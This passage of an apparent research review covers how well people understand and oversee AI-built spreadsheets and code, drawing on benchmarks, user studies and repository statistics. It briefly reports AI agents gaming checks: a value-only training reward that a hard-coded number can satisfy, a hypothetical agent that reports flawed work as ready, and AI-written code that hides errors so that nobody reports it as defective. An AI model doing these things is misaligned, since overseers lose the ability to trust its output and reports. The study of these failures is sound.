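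A full agent goes further and edits the workbook itself. Chi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Spreadsheet-RL*, publish the instructions for theirs, which tell it to inspect the relevant cells, plan the smallest edit that will do the job, make the edit, and then check the values and formulas it has affected. Suppose the owner of the furniture shop asks such an agent to add a sheet that forecasts next year's sales of each product, assuming 5% growth. The work might go like this:

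1. The agent reads the column headings and some of the rows to learn how the sales table is organised.
2. It adds a sheet called Forecast and lists the shop's 20 products in column A.
3. In column B it writes a formula that adds up this year's sales of the first product, and copies it down for the other 19.
4. In column C it multiplies each of those figures by 1.05.
5. It puts a total at the bottom, checks that no cell shows an error message, and reports that the forecast is ready.

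The owner sees a tidy table of products and figures, with a short summary in the chat panel. Suppose the agent has made two mistakes. The formulas in column B stop at row 900, so they miss the last ten sales, and the forecast for one sofa is a typed number, 41,500, instead of a formula. Neither mistake is visible because each cell displays only its result.

The owner has to click on a cell in column B, read its formula and check where the sales end on the sales sheet to find the wrong range. Finding the typed number means clicking on each of the 20 forecasts, or setting Excel to display formulas and noticing the one cell without one. If 41,500 is correct today, checking the results won't reveal the problem. It will become visible only when the owner changes the growth rate and one of the 20 forecasts stays the same.

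Asking the agent to add a check may not help either. The check might compare the totals on the new sheet and the sales table, but if both formulas stop at row 900, the totals will agree.

A careful owner could inspect a spreadsheet of 20 products in a few minutes, but business workbooks are much bigger. The 321 tasks in *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), based on material such as financial reports and company filings, involve an average of about 12 worksheets and 594 changes to cells. Reading all those changes at ten seconds a cell would take more than an hour and a half, though less if many were copies of one formula.

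### How well agents do on spreadsheet tasks

Early language models were poor at spreadsheets. Thorne (2025), in *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets*, recalls tests from 2023 in which GPT-3.5 regularly made things up and showed little ability to reason. By 2025 the results were mixed. When Thorne asked 17 models for a formula to merge two lists of names, remove duplicates and sort the rest by surname, only three got it right. Excel rejected many of the other formulas, so those failures were at least obvious.

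Models have improved a great deal since then, but unevenly. *Back to the Future* (2026) tested six leading models on 150 tasks, in each of which the model had to recreate something removed from a real workbook. The models did best on formulas and solved almost none of the tasks involving pivot tables, which summarise a larger table by category. In *SpreadsheetBench 2*, agents failed mainly because they inspected too little of the workbook or edited the wrong cells.

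The most recent scores come from *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026), which tests AI on reading workbooks rather than building them. Professionals from 13 fields wrote its 70 requests about complete workbooks and data files, asking, for example, which products a factory may start making. Of the 20 model set-ups available in September 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with 38.3% of its attempts fully correct. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 30.3%, and the median was 19.3%.

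These scores understate how well the models would do in everyday use. Each author started from work in which AI models had already failed them, so the tasks are harder than average. The marking is also strict, because a typical answer must meet about 11 requirements and fails if it misses one. A model that met each requirement 92% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 40% of attempts. Progress is fast, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 28 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

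The failures are more worrying than the scores. One question about rents required a list of tenancies, and a model left out three that qualified only because the tenant could end the lease early. Those three were on a separate tab, and a filter hid one of them. The answer would have looked complete to anyone who didn't already know about the early exits. Human inspectors also find errors of omission hard to spot.

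Training methods could also let through faults like the typed sofa forecast. Chi and colleagues reward their agent when the cells it was asked to change match those in a correct version of the workbook. The comparison can include formulas, but its simplest form covers only values. In that case, a typed number earns the same reward as a formula that gives the same result, even though only the formula will update when the data changes.

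### Whether people check and understand the result

Kumar and colleagues compared two ways of using the same agent. In one, it started work immediately. In the other, it asked questions and proposed a plan, which the user could change before any work began. Only 10 of the 24 participants changed the first plan. Two edited it directly on the screen, although 14 spoke positively about being able to do so. The two methods produced similar spreadsheets, and nearly everyone was very satisfied with the results of both.

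The researchers suggest that people value such controls even when they hardly use them, because the controls make them feel in charge. That feeling may make the agent more pleasant to use, but a person can have it without having read any of the workbook's formulas. Participants wouldn't have learned about the formulas from the plan they approved either, since the agent had instructions to leave out technical details and keep to seven one-sentence steps. The study didn't measure whether the formulas were right or whether participants understood them. The tasks were also personal and low-stakes, so people had little reason to check carefully.

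*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring understanding. The 16 participants, mostly graduate students, each did one financial task with an ordinary agent and another with an experimental agent called PISTA. PISTA pauses whenever it has changed data or made a decision that affects later steps. It explains what it did, shows the formula, and lets the user correct that step before it continues. After each task, participants explained aloud what the agent had done and why, and the researchers counted the separate points each participant made about steps, reasons, formulas and errors.

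Participants made an average of 4.38 points after using PISTA and 2.94 after using the ordinary agent. So people can understand more of an AI-built spreadsheet if they take part while the agent builds it. But the finished work was hardly better, with participants meeting 53% of the requirements with PISTA and 50% with the ordinary agent. They noticed 2.12 problems per session with PISTA and 1.75 without it, a small difference in a study of this size. Only six of the 16 used the feature that displays the formulas. One participant said they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" when checking PISTA's work because they trusted it more.

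Before the experiment, 69% of the participants said they double-check an AI's calculations by hand. These self-reports are weak evidence, especially since spreadsheet builders tend to be overconfident. In the team's earlier trial with eight other people, four complained that the calculations were hidden behind the values on the screen. They could click on a cell to see its formula, but this was impractical when the agent had changed a large range.

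Neither study followed the spreadsheets after the session ended, so they can't show whether the people who asked for a workbook could still explain it a month later, or whether a colleague who inherited it could change it safely. Both matter more for debt than how well someone can explain the workbook a few minutes after the agent finishes.

### Scripts and apps

Both studies were of spreadsheets, so they are only indirect evidence about the scripts and apps that people now make by describing what they want. Scripts and apps are probably harder to oversee, because a spreadsheet displays its intermediate results in cells, while a script may show nothing until it finishes.

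Suppose a receptionist at a clinic asks an AI system for a script that runs every weekday morning and emails a reminder to each patient with an appointment the next day. The receptionist tries it on a Tuesday and it works. But on Fridays the script looks for Saturday appointments, finds none and stops, so patients with Monday appointments never get a reminder. No error message appears, and the receptionist can't read the code. The first sign of trouble may be a rise in missed Monday appointments.

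Errors can spread further when an app collects other people's data. Ko and colleagues describe volunteers who built websites after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. One favoured letting people enter information in almost any form, to keep the system flexible. Nothing checked the entries, so the software carried errors into a new database. These volunteers knew how to build a website, but an AI system lets people without that experience build one too.

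None of these works measures how many AI-built scripts and apps stay in use, or for how long. The spreadsheet figures suggest that a small share could last for years and eventually make up most of what an organisation relies on. But people may discard an app more readily than a spreadsheet if an AI system can rebuild it in minutes. That would limit the debt, as long as somebody still knows what the app should do.

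### The case for AI-built spreadsheets

People set a low standard for agents to beat, because they get about 3.9% of spreadsheet cells wrong in laboratory experiments and feel confident anyway. Pricing a wall, a task researchers have given people since the 1990s, allows a rough comparison. *Development and Experimentation of a Software Tool for Identifying High Risk Spreadsheets* (Shubbak and Thorne, 2016) reports that 38% of participants with a background in information systems made errors in a 1996 experiment by Panko. When Thorne gave the task to 20 models in 2025, 16 reached the right price. The models may have done better because they had seen this well-known exercise in training, but models have also improved considerably since that test.

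The best agents therefore quite likely already make fewer errors per cell than people do on routine work. To settle the question, researchers would have to give people and agents the same workbooks to build, then count the wrong cells in the same way for both. None of these benchmarks does this.

Even if agents made fewer errors per cell than people, their spreadsheets might contain just as many errors, because agents build bigger ones. A person who gets 3.9% of cells wrong in a spreadsheet of 50 formulas makes about two errors. An agent with a tenth of that error rate also makes about two if it writes 600 formulas. The person is much more likely to find the errors, because they wrote all the formulas themselves and have far fewer to check.

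AI can also audit spreadsheets, including old ones that people built. Shubbak and Thorne point out that organisations have too many spreadsheets to audit them all, and their tool only ranks which ones to audit first. The two university offices had more than 39,000 spreadsheets on their network. Even at 3.25 hours each, the time auditors spent in one of the quicker audits, one person would need about 70 years to check them all. Most were probably no longer in use, but an organisation could afford to have AI look at every one.

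The 2025 models were already about as good as people at finding simple errors. Thorne gave 20 of them a profit-and-loss spreadsheet containing 12 deliberate mistakes. They found 67% on average, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12. People find about 60% in comparable experiments with different spreadsheets. The models did much worse on a second test, with formulas for classifying triangles, where none noticed that two formulas returned the wrong side. Current models may no longer miss such errors.

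Software finds some faults more easily than people do. Cheng's tool, for example, groups neighbouring cells that share a formula pattern and lists the exceptions separately. A number typed over a formula, like the sofa forecast, should show up as an exception in a column of formulas.

AI could also make inherited spreadsheets easier to understand. In 2010, Hermans and colleagues built a tool that drew diagrams of how data moved through a workbook, and analysts at Robeco found that the diagrams helped them explain spreadsheets to colleagues. A current model could add a written explanation of each worksheet and answer questions about it. This would meet most of the needs the analysts described, because they mainly wanted to know how the cells and worksheets were connected, and the file contains that information.

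The reasons behind a spreadsheet are often missing from the file. Garre and colleagues note that people who use a workbook every day know which tab is out of date and which figure the finance department trusts, but that the file rarely contains this information in one place. An AI auditor could list the suspicious cells in minutes, but somebody would still have to judge which were real errors, as the builders did for Powell and colleagues. The builder of an old spreadsheet may still be around to ask, but a person who had an agent build one may never have known why a formula stops at row 900.

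## How well people understand code that AI wrote for them

Researchers have tested how well people understand program code after working on it with more or less help from AI. Three of five such experiments found that people who relied more on AI understood less. The other two found almost no difference.

### Why writing code builds understanding

Suppose a programmer needs a function that removes the line break at the end of a text, and first writes one that deletes the last character. This leaves a stray character in texts from Windows, which marks the end of a line with two characters where Linux uses one. It also deletes part of the text when there is no line break at the end. The programmer notices a wrong result, works out the cause and changes the code. By the time the function works, they know how it handles each kind of text and why it needs the extra code.

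The programmer only wanted a working function, but learned this because each failure corrected a wrong idea about what the code would do. This knowledge is a small part of what Naur called a program's theory. Someone who asks an AI system for the same function can skip this step, as Storey noted, because the first version will probably handle all these cases.

If this account is right, people should know less about AI-written code than about their own, and the gap should be smaller for those who still do some of the thinking.

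### Hunting for planted faults

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) ran the most direct test, reported in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*. They gave 35 students, university staff and professional developers three small Java programming tasks: removing a final line break (as in the example above), converting a percentage into a grade, and calculating an invoice. Each person wrote one function by hand, produced another with a chatbot's help, and only read the description of the third. Because everyone took part in all three conditions (a crossover design), a weak programmer lowered all three averages rather than just one. The researchers also varied which task went with which condition.

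Participants thought the study was about code quality and speed, so they had no special reason to examine their code closely. Once a function passed the researchers' tests, an experimenter planted four faults in it, for example by turning a plus into a minus or reversing a condition. The participants then had to find the faults by reading the code. For the task they had only read about, they looked for five faults in a ready-made solution.

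| | Own code | AI-assisted code | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Estimated seconds per fault | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |
| Markings that were false alarms | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The estimated times adjust for differences between tasks and between participants. People did best on their own code by every measure, but their results with AI-assisted code were closer to their results with their own code than to those with unseen code. People evidently learn something about the code by writing prompts, judging the answers and fitting them into a program. The data are compatible with people being anywhere from 1% to 38% faster on their own code than on AI-assisted code, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

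The results for unseen code may be the better guide to what happens when agents work alone. If an agent merges code that nobody reads, anyone who opens it later is like the participants who had seen only a description of the code. Those participants missed a third of the faults, and took 2.7 times as long to find each of the others as they took to find a fault in their own code.

Programming took an average of 14 minutes 31 seconds with the chatbot and 24 minutes 41 seconds without it. Participants later spent only 30 seconds longer searching the AI-assisted function for faults, so they would have to search it about 20 times to lose the ten minutes they had saved. But the share of faults they missed rose from 11.5% to 20%. That probably matters more than the extra seconds, because a single missed fault in an invoice program can cost far more than ten minutes of a programmer's time.

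Screen recordings suggest that participants didn't use the time they saved to do more checking. Twenty-five ran the test suite on code they wrote themselves and 27 on code they wrote with AI, and most other kinds of checking were about equally common with and without AI. Ten people said they had checked the generated code only superficially. One, who said "That's a problem for my future self," had moved on as soon as the tests passed.

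Some participants were affected much more than average. Oertel and colleagues found that people were significantly slower to find faults if they had copied much of the task description into their prompts and taken much of their final code from the chatbot's replies. People who rated themselves as more skilled with AI tools were also significantly slower. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis. Participants also chose how much to rely on the chatbot, so some of the effect may come from weaker programmers relying on it more.

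The experiment could have understated or overstated the gap. Each task involved a single function, small enough to read in a minute or two, and several participants expected the gap to grow with larger programs. Participants also looked for the faults in the same session, while the code was still fresh. They said they had found 59% of the faults in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the AI-assisted code. The advantage of having written the code might shrink after a few months as people forget it, though they could still remember the reasons for a design after forgetting the exact lines.

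The chatbot was also weak. It used a small model, Qwen3-32B, which ran on the researchers' own computer with reasoning switched off. When they gave it only the description of the grade task, its first attempt failed all ten times. Participants therefore had to make repairs, which gave them a chance to learn. A stronger model would leave them fewer repairs to learn from, but Oertel and colleagues note that it might also write code closer to what people expect, which would make the code easier to understand.

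### A larger loss with an agent

An experiment with a coding agent found a bigger gap. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web variant of noughts and crosses with a 5 × 5 board and two symbols per turn. Half worked with an agent that edited their files directly. The other half had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt everything themselves. None of the students knew that a test would follow.

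For the test, a language model wrote 12 questions on the spot about each student's own code. Some were about which functions the code contained, and others were about what a particular piece was for or what would happen if it changed. The students with the agent had built better games in less time than those with the chatbot, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the test. This means the typical agent user scored lower than roughly four in five chatbot users.

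The gap was clear in three of the four kinds of question, but not in those about what would happen if a piece of code changed. Those questions are the most relevant to maintaining a program, so the overall score may overstate the practical loss.

Students then had 20 minutes to extend their game, for example by adding a reset button. This time everyone had only the chatbot. The former agent users did about as well as the others, or slightly better, because they started from more complete code. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for how well the first version worked, the original chatbot users did better. That adjustment probably overstates their advantage, since a student who matched the agent's work largely by hand is likely to be a better programmer, and the researchers' short quiz on background knowledge can only partly correct for this. Still, better code seems to have made up for weaker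 understanding, at least for small changes made straight away.

The agent also made it harder to tell from a student's game how well they understood the code. Among students who used the chatbot, those who knew more about web programming built better games. With the agent, beginners' games were as good as experts', but the beginners still understood less of the code.

### Learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people who use AI learn the tools their code depends on. They had 52 developers complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) for running several jobs at once. None of the developers had used Trio before. Half could consult a chatbot that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

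The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, so the true gap may be slightly smaller than those averages suggest. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which test a skill that anyone supervising AI-written code needs, identifying what is wrong with a piece of code and why. The AI group also wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing to the chatbot.

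Errors help explain the result. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors, and the typical AI user ran into one. Many were simple slips, but fixing some of the others required learning how Trio works. Typing seems to matter much less, since AI users who copied the chatbot's code out by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it. So people probably learn from writing code because they have to solve the problem themselves.

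### Working in code that already existed

The results differ when the questions cover a program that other people wrote earlier. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students added features to a web application of about 3,800 lines, first without AI and then with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. With Copilot, their code passed an average of 7.2 out of 13 tests, up from 4.2, and they finished the first part of the task in half the time. On questions about the application, they scored 48% with Copilot and 52% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

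Everyone used Copilot second, when they already knew the application, which should have raised their scores. Copilot could therefore have slightly reduced their understanding, even though the results were nearly equal. One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first solution, but got only a third of the marks on the questions.

Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, also found little difference on average. Their 21 students had to add user registration to an online shop with nearly 250 files, then sketch how its parts fitted together and answer questions about the details. Students with ChatGPT scored 0.59 out of 1, and students without it scored 0.62. With groups this small, the margin of error on that difference is about plus or minus 0.22, so the experiment could easily have missed a loss as large as the one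 Shen and Tamkin found.

The students varied far more within each group than between groups. Alakmeh and colleagues sorted them into three types by how much they depended on AI to understand the shop's code, plan the change and carry it out. The eight "AI-steered" students, who depended on it most, scored 0.36 on average, about half as much as the other types. Four of the five who had ChatGPT for the first task finished it, but none of the eight finished any task without AI, including a similar second task that everyone had to do unaided.

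The firmer finding is that people who understood little of the shop's code could still deliver a working feature, as long as they had ChatGPT. The low scores don't show that AI destroyed these eight students' understanding. Three of them never had access to AI during the experiment, and the researchers had used the comprehension results when they sorted people into types, which partly explains why this group scored low.

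### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement probably comes from what people were tested on. The experiments that found a loss of understanding tested people on code they had just produced or a library they had just used. Qiao and colleagues and Alakmeh and colleagues asked students mainly about existing programs, and other people had written nearly all the code the questions covered. People who use AI can lose only the understanding they would otherwise have gained, and they wouldn't gain much from an hour or two in an unfamiliar codebase.

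How much people delegate matters too. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI users and grouped them by how they worked. The groups that had the chatbot write all the code, came to rely on it for the second task, or repeatedly asked it to fix their errors averaged 24% to 39% on the quiz. The groups that asked only about concepts, or asked for explanations along with the code, averaged 65% to 86%, about as well as people without AI or better. The highest average came from a group of two people who had the chatbot write the code, much as the heaviest delegators did, but then asked it questions until they understood the result.

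Balepur and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. Students who mostly know what they want can tell an agent which parts of the page to change and how. Those who did this at least once averaged 74% on the comprehension test, compared with 65% for students who copied requirements from the task description. Copying accounted for 79% of prompts.

People who keep checking the code understand more of it. In Qiao and colleagues' study, the half of students with higher comprehension scores went back an average of 10.8 times to look at code they had just written while using Copilot, compared with 2.3 times for the lower-scoring half. The lower-scoring half spent three times as large a share of their session reading Copilot's replies. In the agent experiment, students who approved changes one file at a time averaged 78%, and those who let changes through by sending the next prompt averaged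 62%. Even those who approved file by file scored below the average of the chatbot users, who had written most of the code themselves.

All these comparisons involve small groups, some of only two to seven people, and the participants chose how to work. The students who reviewed each file also knew more about web programming beforehand. Careful habits may build understanding, but people who already understand code may also find it easier to check. Only an experiment that assigns people different ways of working could separate these two effects.

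Studies of learning with AI more generally show the same split. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with 211 people in which access to AI raised later scores on a test without it, mostly among those who had used AI to explain concepts. In trials with 1,222 people in total, AI harmed later unaided performance, mainly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (Mahmoud, 2026) describes a pooled analysis of studies in science and technology teaching that found a benefit on average. However, the individual results varied enormously, and the benefit disappeared after a correction for unpublished studies with disappointing results.

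The less favourable results are probably the better guide to how well people understand AI-built artifacts. The experiments used tools such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are well behind the best agents of late 2026. A current agent can often finish a day's work with little help, so its user meets fewer errors and has less reason to look at the code. Shen and Tamkin expected agents to cause a larger loss of understanding than the chatbot in their experiment did. Current agents can also give better explanations, but only to users who ask for them.

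### How people skip the understanding in practice

Students on a long project have to keep working with their code, unlike participants in a laboratory study. Ahmad (2026), in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, analysed 621 diary entries by 207 students at Karlstad University in Sweden. The students spent eight weeks in teams of four to six building an app with features such as mood tracking and a step counter, and could use any AI tools they liked.

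Some students pasted in code that worked and moved on without understanding it. This caused trouble only when a later stage of the project required a change. One student then had "a really hard time to even understand simplest syntax" of the language the code was in. Others relied on ChatGPT for so long that they put less effort into reading documentation and tracing errors themselves. A student who was new to the framework React Native said that ChatGPT had been a good introduction but had "become a crutch".

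Students also accepted faulty code because they didn't know enough to see what was wrong with it. Ahmad describes this as a trap. People turn to AI because they lack knowledge, so they can't check its answers, and if they keep relying on it, they don't acquire that knowledge. Telling students to verify what AI gives them is therefore not enough.

ChatGPT also usually couldn't see the rest of the project, so its code often didn't fit. Ahmad counts this as a source of comprehension debt, because many students didn't understand the code well enough to adapt it. But the poor fit also meant that students needed some understanding to use the code. One wrote that code they didn't understand "would still be hard to integrate". An agent that can read and edit the whole project largely removes this obstacle, so its users have one less reason to learn how the project fits together.

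Some students instead used AI mostly to explain things, and one rewrote the AI's code and made sure they understood it before using it. The diaries contain only what students chose to write about themselves, so they can't show how common each habit was or how much anyone understood. They are more useful for showing when poor understanding becomes a problem. A student could finish a feature in one two-week stage and discover in the next that they couldn't change it.

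Junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) described a similar loss at work. Most said that learning with AI was faster but shallower than learning through reading, research, and trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, they no longer needed to ask senior colleagues how to implement something. They still asked about the project's conventions, business rules and system design. This is fairly encouraging, because the code often doesn't contain those answers. But senior colleagues may find it harder to tell what a junior developer doesn't know if they no longer hear the basic questions.

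### Whether people notice the gap

A gap in understanding is less dangerous if people know about it, because they can then take more care with code they don't understand. Oertel and colleagues asked participants to rate their understanding of both functions before they looked for faults. Of the 33 participants with usable ratings, 18 gave their own code and the AI-assisted code the same rating, 12 rated their own higher, and three rated the AI-assisted code higher.

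Some of the 18 may have been right, since the functions were short and the average gap was modest. The ratings also had some value, because people who rated a function higher tended to find its faults faster. When the interviewers asked about generated code in general, all 33 agreed that they understood it less well than code they had written, but about half didn't see a difference in the code they had just produced. People's explanations were less reliable. One participant found human-written code easier to follow and gave as an example the unseen function, which an AI system had also written.

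The students who used the agent were more aware of the problem, perhaps because it was worse for them. They reported understanding their code less well than the chatbot users did, and these reports tended to match their test results. They knew they were giving up some understanding but still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy to use. One of them rarely reviewed its changes despite believing that this would be "detrimental in the long run". Spreadsheet builders, by contrast, leave errors in place because they are too sure of their work.

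People can be badly wrong about how much time AI saves them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers carried out 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

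The slowdown has probably ended. In an update on a second trial, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI made developers from the original trial 18% faster and new recruits 4% faster, though both estimates are compatible with no effect. The real gain was probably larger, because 30% to 50% of developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI. Later agents may have helped much more. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic to estimate that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output there, though some colleagues disagree.

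Neither trial measured comprehension. But a developer who accepts code without understanding it is accepting more work later to save time now, and the developers in the first trial thought AI had saved them time when it had actually slowed them down. METR still considers developers' own estimates of their speed potentially quite unreliable.

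## Churn, duplication and defects in AI-written code after it is merged

Project records can show how AI-written code ages, which most of these experiments can't because they lasted no more than a few hours. Most software teams use Git, which records every change with its date and author, so researchers can follow a line of code from the day a team merges it until someone rewrites or deletes it. Academics have done this for thousands of public projects, and GitClear and Faros, two companies that sell tools for measuring developers' work, publish statistics about the code they track.

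*The Acceleration Whiplash* (Faros, 2026) reports that churn rises almost tenfold as teams adopt AI. But *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) found that people don't change code from AI agents any sooner than human-written code in the same projects. These results seem to conflict partly because the two studies counted different things.

### What counts as churn

GitClear's *Coding on Copilot* (Harding and Kloster, 2024) counts a line as churned if a developer reverts or substantially revises it within two weeks. Faros divides the number of lines a team deletes in a quarter by the number it adds, however old the deleted lines are. Rahman and colleagues measure survival, the time until someone first changes or deletes a line.

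Suppose a programmer deletes a 30-line function and merges ten new lines that do the same job. Later in the quarter, the programmer rewrites two of the ten. Git records each rewritten line as one deletion and one addition, so the totals for the quarter are 32 lines deleted and 12 added.

| Measure | Rewrite after one week | Rewrite after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| GitClear: new lines revised within two weeks | 20% | 0% |
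| Faros: lines deleted divided by lines added | 267% | 267% |
| Survival: new lines unchanged at the end of the quarter | 80% | 80% |

Faros's score is high mainly because the programmer removed the old function, which most teams would consider good maintenance. GitClear's score depends on timing, since a rewrite in the third week doesn't count. None of the three measures shows why the programmer rewrote the two lines. The lines may have contained a mistake, or a customer may have asked for something different.

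### How far churn has risen

GitClear's early figures made churn a popular measure of AI's effect on code. Harding and Kloster analysed 153 million changed lines of code and found that two-week churn rose from 3.3% in 2020 to 4.0% in 2022 and 5.5% in 2023, as AI assistants spread. They also projected 7.1% for 2024 by having a GPT-4 assistant fit a curve to the earlier figures.

This is weak evidence that AI caused the rise, because Harding and Kloster didn't know which lines AI had written. They report a correlation of 0.98 between churn and GitHub Copilot use, but they assumed the usage figures, including 0% for 2021 and 30% for 2023. Almost any two things that grew over those years would correlate strongly.

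GitClear later began collecting data on how much each developer uses AI. *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026) compared 2,172 developer-weeks from the last four months of 2025. Regular AI users churned 87 lines a week, while non-users churned nine. Regular users also produced about 4.2 times as much, so they churned a little over twice as much code for the same output.

Even that comparison is partly between different kinds of people. Harding notes that heavy AI users are more likely to be senior engineers or to work at start-ups, and that people may use AI more in weeks when they are already productive. Harding found that regular users produced only about 25% more than they had a year earlier. Most of the 4.2-fold gap in output therefore reflects who uses AI, which probably also affects the gap in churn. In LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era*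 (2026), which covers GitClear's newest data, Harding says that churn has increased "only somewhat".

Faros's figure is much larger. It reports that churn was 861% higher when teams used AI most than when they used it least. The comparison is between each team's two highest-use quarters and its two lowest, drawn from two years of records on 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams.

The ratio of deleted to added lines can't have risen by 861% at a typical team. In Harding and Kloster's data for 2020, developers deleted about one line for every two they added. After an 861% increase, a team that started at that ratio would be deleting nearly five lines for each one it added, and its codebase would soon disappear. This is only a rough check because the two companies classify changes differently. More likely, Faros's figure reflects some teams that had deleted almost nothing before, so even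 a modest change was a huge percentage increase.

Faros also concedes that the figure doesn't distinguish waste from repair. Developers may be replacing AI-written code that proved inadequate, clearing out old systems they never had time to replace, or returning sooner to code they were never happy with. To tell these apart, a company would have to check how old the deleted lines were.

Both firms have a commercial interest in convincing managers that they need better measurements, but neither has simply presented its findings in the most alarming way possible. Faros's concession makes its most striking number less useful, and Harding calls churn far from an "unalloyed signal of bad code".

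### More copying and less tidying

Duplicated code is easier to interpret than churn. If a shop's refund rule appears in three places and a programmer corrects only two of them, some customers will get the wrong refund. The usual remedy is *refactoring*, or reorganising code without changing what it does. In this case, the programmer could move the rule into one function that every part of the program uses. GitClear treats moved lines as a sign of refactoring and copied lines as a sign that programmers didn't refactor.

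Harding and Kloster found that moved lines fell from 25.0% of all changes in 2020 to 16.9% in 2023, while copied lines rose from 8.3% to 10.5%. These figures miss some copying because they count only lines copied within a single commit. In 2024, copied lines outnumbered moved lines for the first time.

GitClear's *Atlas of Developer Analytics* continues the series to 2025, with moved lines below 10% and copied lines at 18%. The 2025 figures may be partly forecasts, because they appear to come from GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025), which uses data up to December 2024 and includes projections for 2025. Reports of the same research also differ on how fast duplication grew. GitClear's page gives a fourfold rise in cloned code, while an earlier LeadDev article gives an eightfold rise in duplicated blocks of at least five lines.

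The newest figures cover 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. According to LeadDev, duplication is up 81% and moved code is down 70%. Work on code that nobody had touched for more than a year has fallen by 74% since 2023. LeadDev says the duplication figure is relative to the time before AI, but if the baseline is 2023, developers were already using AI widely by then.

GitClear's earlier reports gave moved code as a share of all changes. If the newer figures are also shares, developers may be doing as much work on old code as before, while the total number of changes has almost quadrupled. That would be less alarming, but old code would still have to work with far more new code. The fall is also evidence against Faros's suggestion that AI is helping teams clear out old systems, although the two companies have different customers.

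Code that hides errors is up 47%. For example, a payroll program that can't read a timesheet should stop or warn someone, but one that hides errors skips the timesheet and carries on, so an employee doesn't get paid. Harding attributes the increase to AI's tendency to write code that nobody will report as defective. Liu and colleagues independently found the same pattern. The most common flaw in their collection of AI commits was code that catches nearly every kind of error at once, often without dealing with the cause.

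A program that suppresses errors is harder to oversee because, like a spreadsheet, it can fail without a crash that would alert people to the problem.

### Bugs and incidents

Faros also found that teams using AI heavily had 242.7% more incidents (outages and other failures in live systems) per pull request and 54% more bugs per developer. Its 2025 study of more than 10,000 developers found only a 9% rise in bugs per developer, but Faros warns against reading the two studies as a precise trend because they cover different companies and periods. Teams also merged 31.3% more pull requests without review by a person or an AI system, which may have let more faults through.

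The incident figures are hard to reconcile. Incidents per month rose by 57.9%, while incidents per pull request more than tripled. If both figures came from the same teams, those teams must have merged less than half as many pull requests as before, yet Faros reports that each developer merged 16.2% more. The figures probably come from different groups of teams, so "incidents have tripled" is a poor summary of what happened at a typical company.

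Larger pull requests may explain part of the increase in bugs and incidents. Bugs per pull request rose by 28.7%, but the average pull request grew by 51.3%. If both figures applied to the same teams, bugs per changed line would have fallen by about 15%. Faros says it plans to examine whether the increase remains after adjusting for size.

AI use was growing throughout the period, so a team's high-use quarters usually came later. Faros's comparison therefore attributes to AI the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime, such as layoffs or a new product. Faros also published only the measures that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use, so readers don't see the ones that stayed the same.

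### Projects before and after adopting Cursor

A comparison group deals with much of this problem. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2026) compared 806 public projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. They identified adopters by searching for the settings files that Cursor users add to a project, and dated adoption from the first such file. For the comparison group, they chose projects in the same programming language whose activity had followed a similar path over the previous months.

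The study uses a method called *difference-in-differences*. Suppose a project's complexity score rises from 100 to 150 after it adopts Cursor, while the score of similar projects without Cursor rises from 100 to 110 over the same months. The adopter gained 50 points and the others gained 10, so the estimated effect of Cursor is 40 points. This works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without Cursor. Nobody can check that directly, but the two groups had followed similar trends before adoption.

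In the first month after adoption, projects added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have. The gain had faded after two months. Over the whole period, they added about 29% more lines, with no clear change in the number of commits.

The effects on quality lasted longer. Warnings from a code-checking program rose by 30%, and complexity rose by about 42%. The complexity score increases with each branch or loop, and increases more for nested ones, because readers have to keep track of more possibilities. Duplication rose by 7%, which was too small to distinguish from chance, so this study gives only weak support to GitClear's findings on copying.

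Much of this extra debt came from having more code. When He and colleagues accounted for the growth of each codebase, Cursor had no clear effect on warnings. The rise in complexity shrank to 9% but didn't disappear, which suggests that projects using Cursor ended up with somewhat more complicated code for their size.

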